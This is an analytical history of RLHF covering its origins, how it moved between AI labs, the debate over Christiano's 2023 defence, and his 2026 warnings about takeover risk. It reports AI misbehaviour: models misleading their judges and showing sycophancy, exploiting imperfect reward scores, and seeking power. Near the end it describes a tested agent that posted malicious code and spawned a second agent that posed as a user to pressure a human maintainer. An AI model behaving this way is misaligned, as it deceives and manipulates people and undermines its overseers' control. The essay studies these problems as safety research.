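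In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues made this a research programme at DeepMind. They assumed that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that people can usually judge a result more easily than they can produce it. But some results are too long or technical for people to judge without help. If a model writes a fantasy novel, for instance, nobody can read a new draft after every training step. Leike and colleagues proposed training other models to help the reader by summarising the plot or checking the prose. These models would also be trained through reward modeling, so they called the approach recursive reward modeling.

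Leike and colleagues described their approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that this leaves the organisation that builds a product to decide whose preferences count.

Ziegler and colleagues chose to work on language partly because other proposals for oversight depended on it. In one, called amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for a model to answer. In another, called debate, two models argue and a person judges. Both need models that can discuss complicated ideas with people. They also had a technical motive, since they thought neither imitation nor automatic scores could produce good dialogue or summaries.

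In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) explained that he had never expected simple RLHF to be a complete solution, because people can misjudge the consequences of an action and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies for these problems. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong with it. He worked on RLHF partly to change their minds.

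### How people carried the method between companies

At OpenAI in 2017, Christiano considered simulating the human judgments, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real ones. In mid-2017, Christiano and Alec Radford built a prototype with an LSTM language model, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined at about the same time, started a larger team in 2018, which completed the GPT-2 experiments in 2019.

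| Researcher | Part in RLHF | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Tom Brown | The 2017 comparisons and the GPT-2 experiments | Co-founded Anthropic in 2021 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Started the team behind the GPT-2 experiments | DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow, then the UK's AI Security Institute |
| Paul Christiano | Led the 2017 project and took over Irving's team | Alignment Research Center, US AI Safety Institute, OpenAI's board |
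| Jan Leike | The 2017 comparisons and the 2018 research programme, at DeepMind | Took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, then joined Anthropic in 2024 |
| John Schulman | PPO and ChatGPT | Anthropic in 2024, then Thinking Machines in 2025 |

Christiano had left OpenAI to work on methods for aligning future systems by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him. Some of his former team, led by Ryan Lowe, had begun applying RLHF to OpenAI's products, and this work led to InstructGPT.

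These moves help explain why Anthropic and DeepMind had both trained chat models on human judgments before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The method also spread through detailed papers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Meta could draw on by 2023 when it trained Llama 2.

### Christiano's defence and his critics

Christiano published his essay in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, when some people in AI safety had begun to regret RLHF. He argued that researchers needed to build the basic method before they could study its failures or persuade others to take those failures seriously. He also argued that work on RLHF helped researchers develop debate and recursive reward modeling, which use many of the same parts.

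He thought RLHF had sped up AI progress only slightly. He called it "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitation worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent then, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He also argued that holding back a useful method would only lead to faster progress later, when people discovered what their models could do.

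Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied under the essay that ChatGPT alone had probably added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. He worried especially that it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, companies he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories. Another commenter argued that Christiano's defence undermined itself, because his work had achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and had sped up a dangerous technology if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier has real effects, both good and bad, that have to be weighed against each other.

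Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about money than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed eight to 16. Habryka's guess was higher mainly because he thought this money would go more directly into building general AI, and because he allowed for a small chance that the race had changed a great deal.

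### Checking the factual claims

ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than RLHF, contrary to Habryka's claim that RLHF was approximately the only difference. It also had a newer starting model, specially written training conversations and a free web page. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports that InstructGPT models, which were trained on human feedback, became the default for its paying developers in January 2022. They caused no public sensation in the ten months before ChatGPT, which supports Christiano's view that the chat page mattered a great deal. But OpenAI is unlikely to have made these models the default if human feedback had added little commercial value.

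Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well goes further than the published experiments support. Models trained on comparisons clearly beat supervised ones in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) and in the InstructGPT tests, although neither project spent its whole labeling budget on written examples.

As his own evidence, Christiano compared two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and said the differences were real but modest. Another commenter explained that OpenAI had trained the older model to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, and the newer one with PPO against a reward model. Both had therefore learned from human judgments, so the comparison is better evidence about the effects of PPO than about those of human feedback. The two models may also have had different pretraining data. Some of the disagreement arose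 because some people use "RLHF" only for reinforcement learning against a reward model, while others use it for any training on human ratings.

In February 2023 Habryka cited new evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and had been hostile to users. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, training by imitation had failed to make a usable product. But Sydney also repeated itself a lot, a fault that Google's LaMDA and text-davinci-002 had avoided without reinforcement learning, so careless training could explain the failure.

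The remaining question is whether someone else would have developed RLHF soon afterwards. Habryka said that Anthropic was the only other laboratory with its own version before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff came from OpenAI. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but Irving had worked on that. A summariser from 2019 is better evidence for Christiano. Böhm and colleagues, a separate academic group, trained it with a reward learned from human ratings in the same month as the GPT-2 experiments. Their work makes it likely that the idea would have spread, but their system was too small to make it likely that a company would have built a product on it by 2022.

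### Whether RLHF hides problems

Some critics also objected that RLHF removes behaviour that looks bad to labelers, so a model may keep a fault but stop showing it. Developers might then think the model is safe and never look for a more fundamental fix.

Christiano replied that developers can still train models without RLHF if they want to see the original faults, and that they would use cruder fixes if RLHF were unavailable. He also expected RLHF to provide realistic examples of models misleading their judges, and it did so in later experiments on sycophancy and on persuasive wrong answers. Finding these examples did not fix the problem, and OpenAI still had no standard test for sycophancy in April 2025, although Sharma and colleagues had measured it in 2023.

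Christiano thought the most convincing argument against his work was that it came too early. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Researchers could have spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale and returned to RLHF later.

### Which limits belong to the method

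*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) sorts the method's known problems into those developers could deal with by doing RLHF better and those that are fundamental. It counts a problem as fundamental if a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF. The table gives the main examples.

| Part of the method | Better practice could fix | Fundamental |
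|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Biased, careless or malicious labelers; labelers who can't see all the relevant information | Tasks too hard for people to judge; models that mislead their judges; the trade-off between cost and quality |
| Reward model | Wrong scores on unfamiliar outputs; expensive evaluation | Values that don't fit into a single score, especially those of a whole society; policies that exploit an imperfect score |
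| Policy | Unstable training; users who trick the model; loss of variety | Bad behaviour in new situations despite correct rewards in training; a tendency to seek power |

Earlier and later experiments mostly fit this division. OpenAI let the judges see depth, which fixed the problem of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, reduced over-optimisation with larger reward models and more data but could not eliminate it. The entry on power had weaker support than the others because it rested mainly on mathematical results about ideal agents.

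The dividing line also depends on what still counts as RLHF. For hard tasks, Christiano preferred to give human judges help from AI, which he considered an improvement to RLHF. Several of the fundamental limits would affect any method that relies on human judgment, including supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards and to disclose how they collect feedback and test their reward models.

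### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that developers "train our AI agents with RL to get as much reward as they can". He had long thought this could lead agents to seek power and hide what they had done, and said that recent incidents showed the danger was no longer only theoretical. He put the risk of losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and cautioned that these estimates were not stable.

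Two months later he gave a series of lectures in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and that the odds would be roughly even if development continued as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published the following week, he said the risk over one year looked closer to 10% than 1%.

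Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the two men called RLHF a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Their reason, in Field's paraphrase, was that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score and does not teach it to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a task, then created a second agent that posed as a user of the software and pressed the human maintainer to accept the code.

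Much of this agrees with what he wrote in 2023, when he already considered RLHF a first step with serious weaknesses. His view of the evidence has changed more. In 2023 he called it a "completely open empirical question" whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions. However, much of agents' training now relies on automatic checks, so an agent that lies to finish a task is stronger evidence against training for reward in general than against training on human comparisons.

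He has also changed his advice about speed. In 2023 he thought it unwise to delay AI by withholding RLHF, but in November 2026 he wanted laboratories to pause work on better algorithms. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him: "I think they should stop that right now". The two positions are compatible, because his 2023 argument assumed that most useful safety work would happen once AI systems were close to being dangerous, and he now thinks they are that close. According to Patel, he thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

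### Who deserves the credit

Patel says in the introduction that Christiano "invented RLHF", but says in the interview that Christiano "helped invent" it. Gibbs (2026) calls Christiano a co-creator in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. "Helped invent" and "co-creator" are more accurate, because researchers in several fields had developed parts of the method.

Lambert and colleagues trace the ideas behind RLHF much further back, from a 1662 textbook on logic through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure to modern economics and control theory. They focus mainly on what went wrong along the way. RLHF treats a person's preferences as the same kind of quantity as an engineering goal with a definite best result, such as minimizing a machine's energy use, even though preferences change over time and depend on how someone asks about them. Researchers in human–computer interaction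 appear in this history mainly as critics, who found that the visual layout of a set of choices affects what people prefer.

Lambert and colleagues date the start of the field for language models to the reward modeling programme that Leike's group published in November 2018. This is too late, because Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler published their work with reward models for translation six months earlier. Lambert and colleagues cite neither that work nor the earlier experiments with dialogue, and they leave out TAMER, the approval-based method of 2008. These gaps are understandable because they were writing about the idea of measuring preferences, but the gaps make the safety researchers look more original than they were.

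Ziegler and colleagues gave earlier work more credit. They cited research on translation, summarisation and dialogue, including Kreutzer's, and took their KL penalty from Jaques. The safety researchers themselves used large neural networks to learn rewards from human comparisons, applied this to pretrained language models, and kept paying for better labels after the first summarisers had only learned to copy.

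If researchers in translation and dialogue were already close to developing RLHF, it would probably have arrived without the safety researchers, who would then deserve less credit for its benefits and less blame for speeding up AI.
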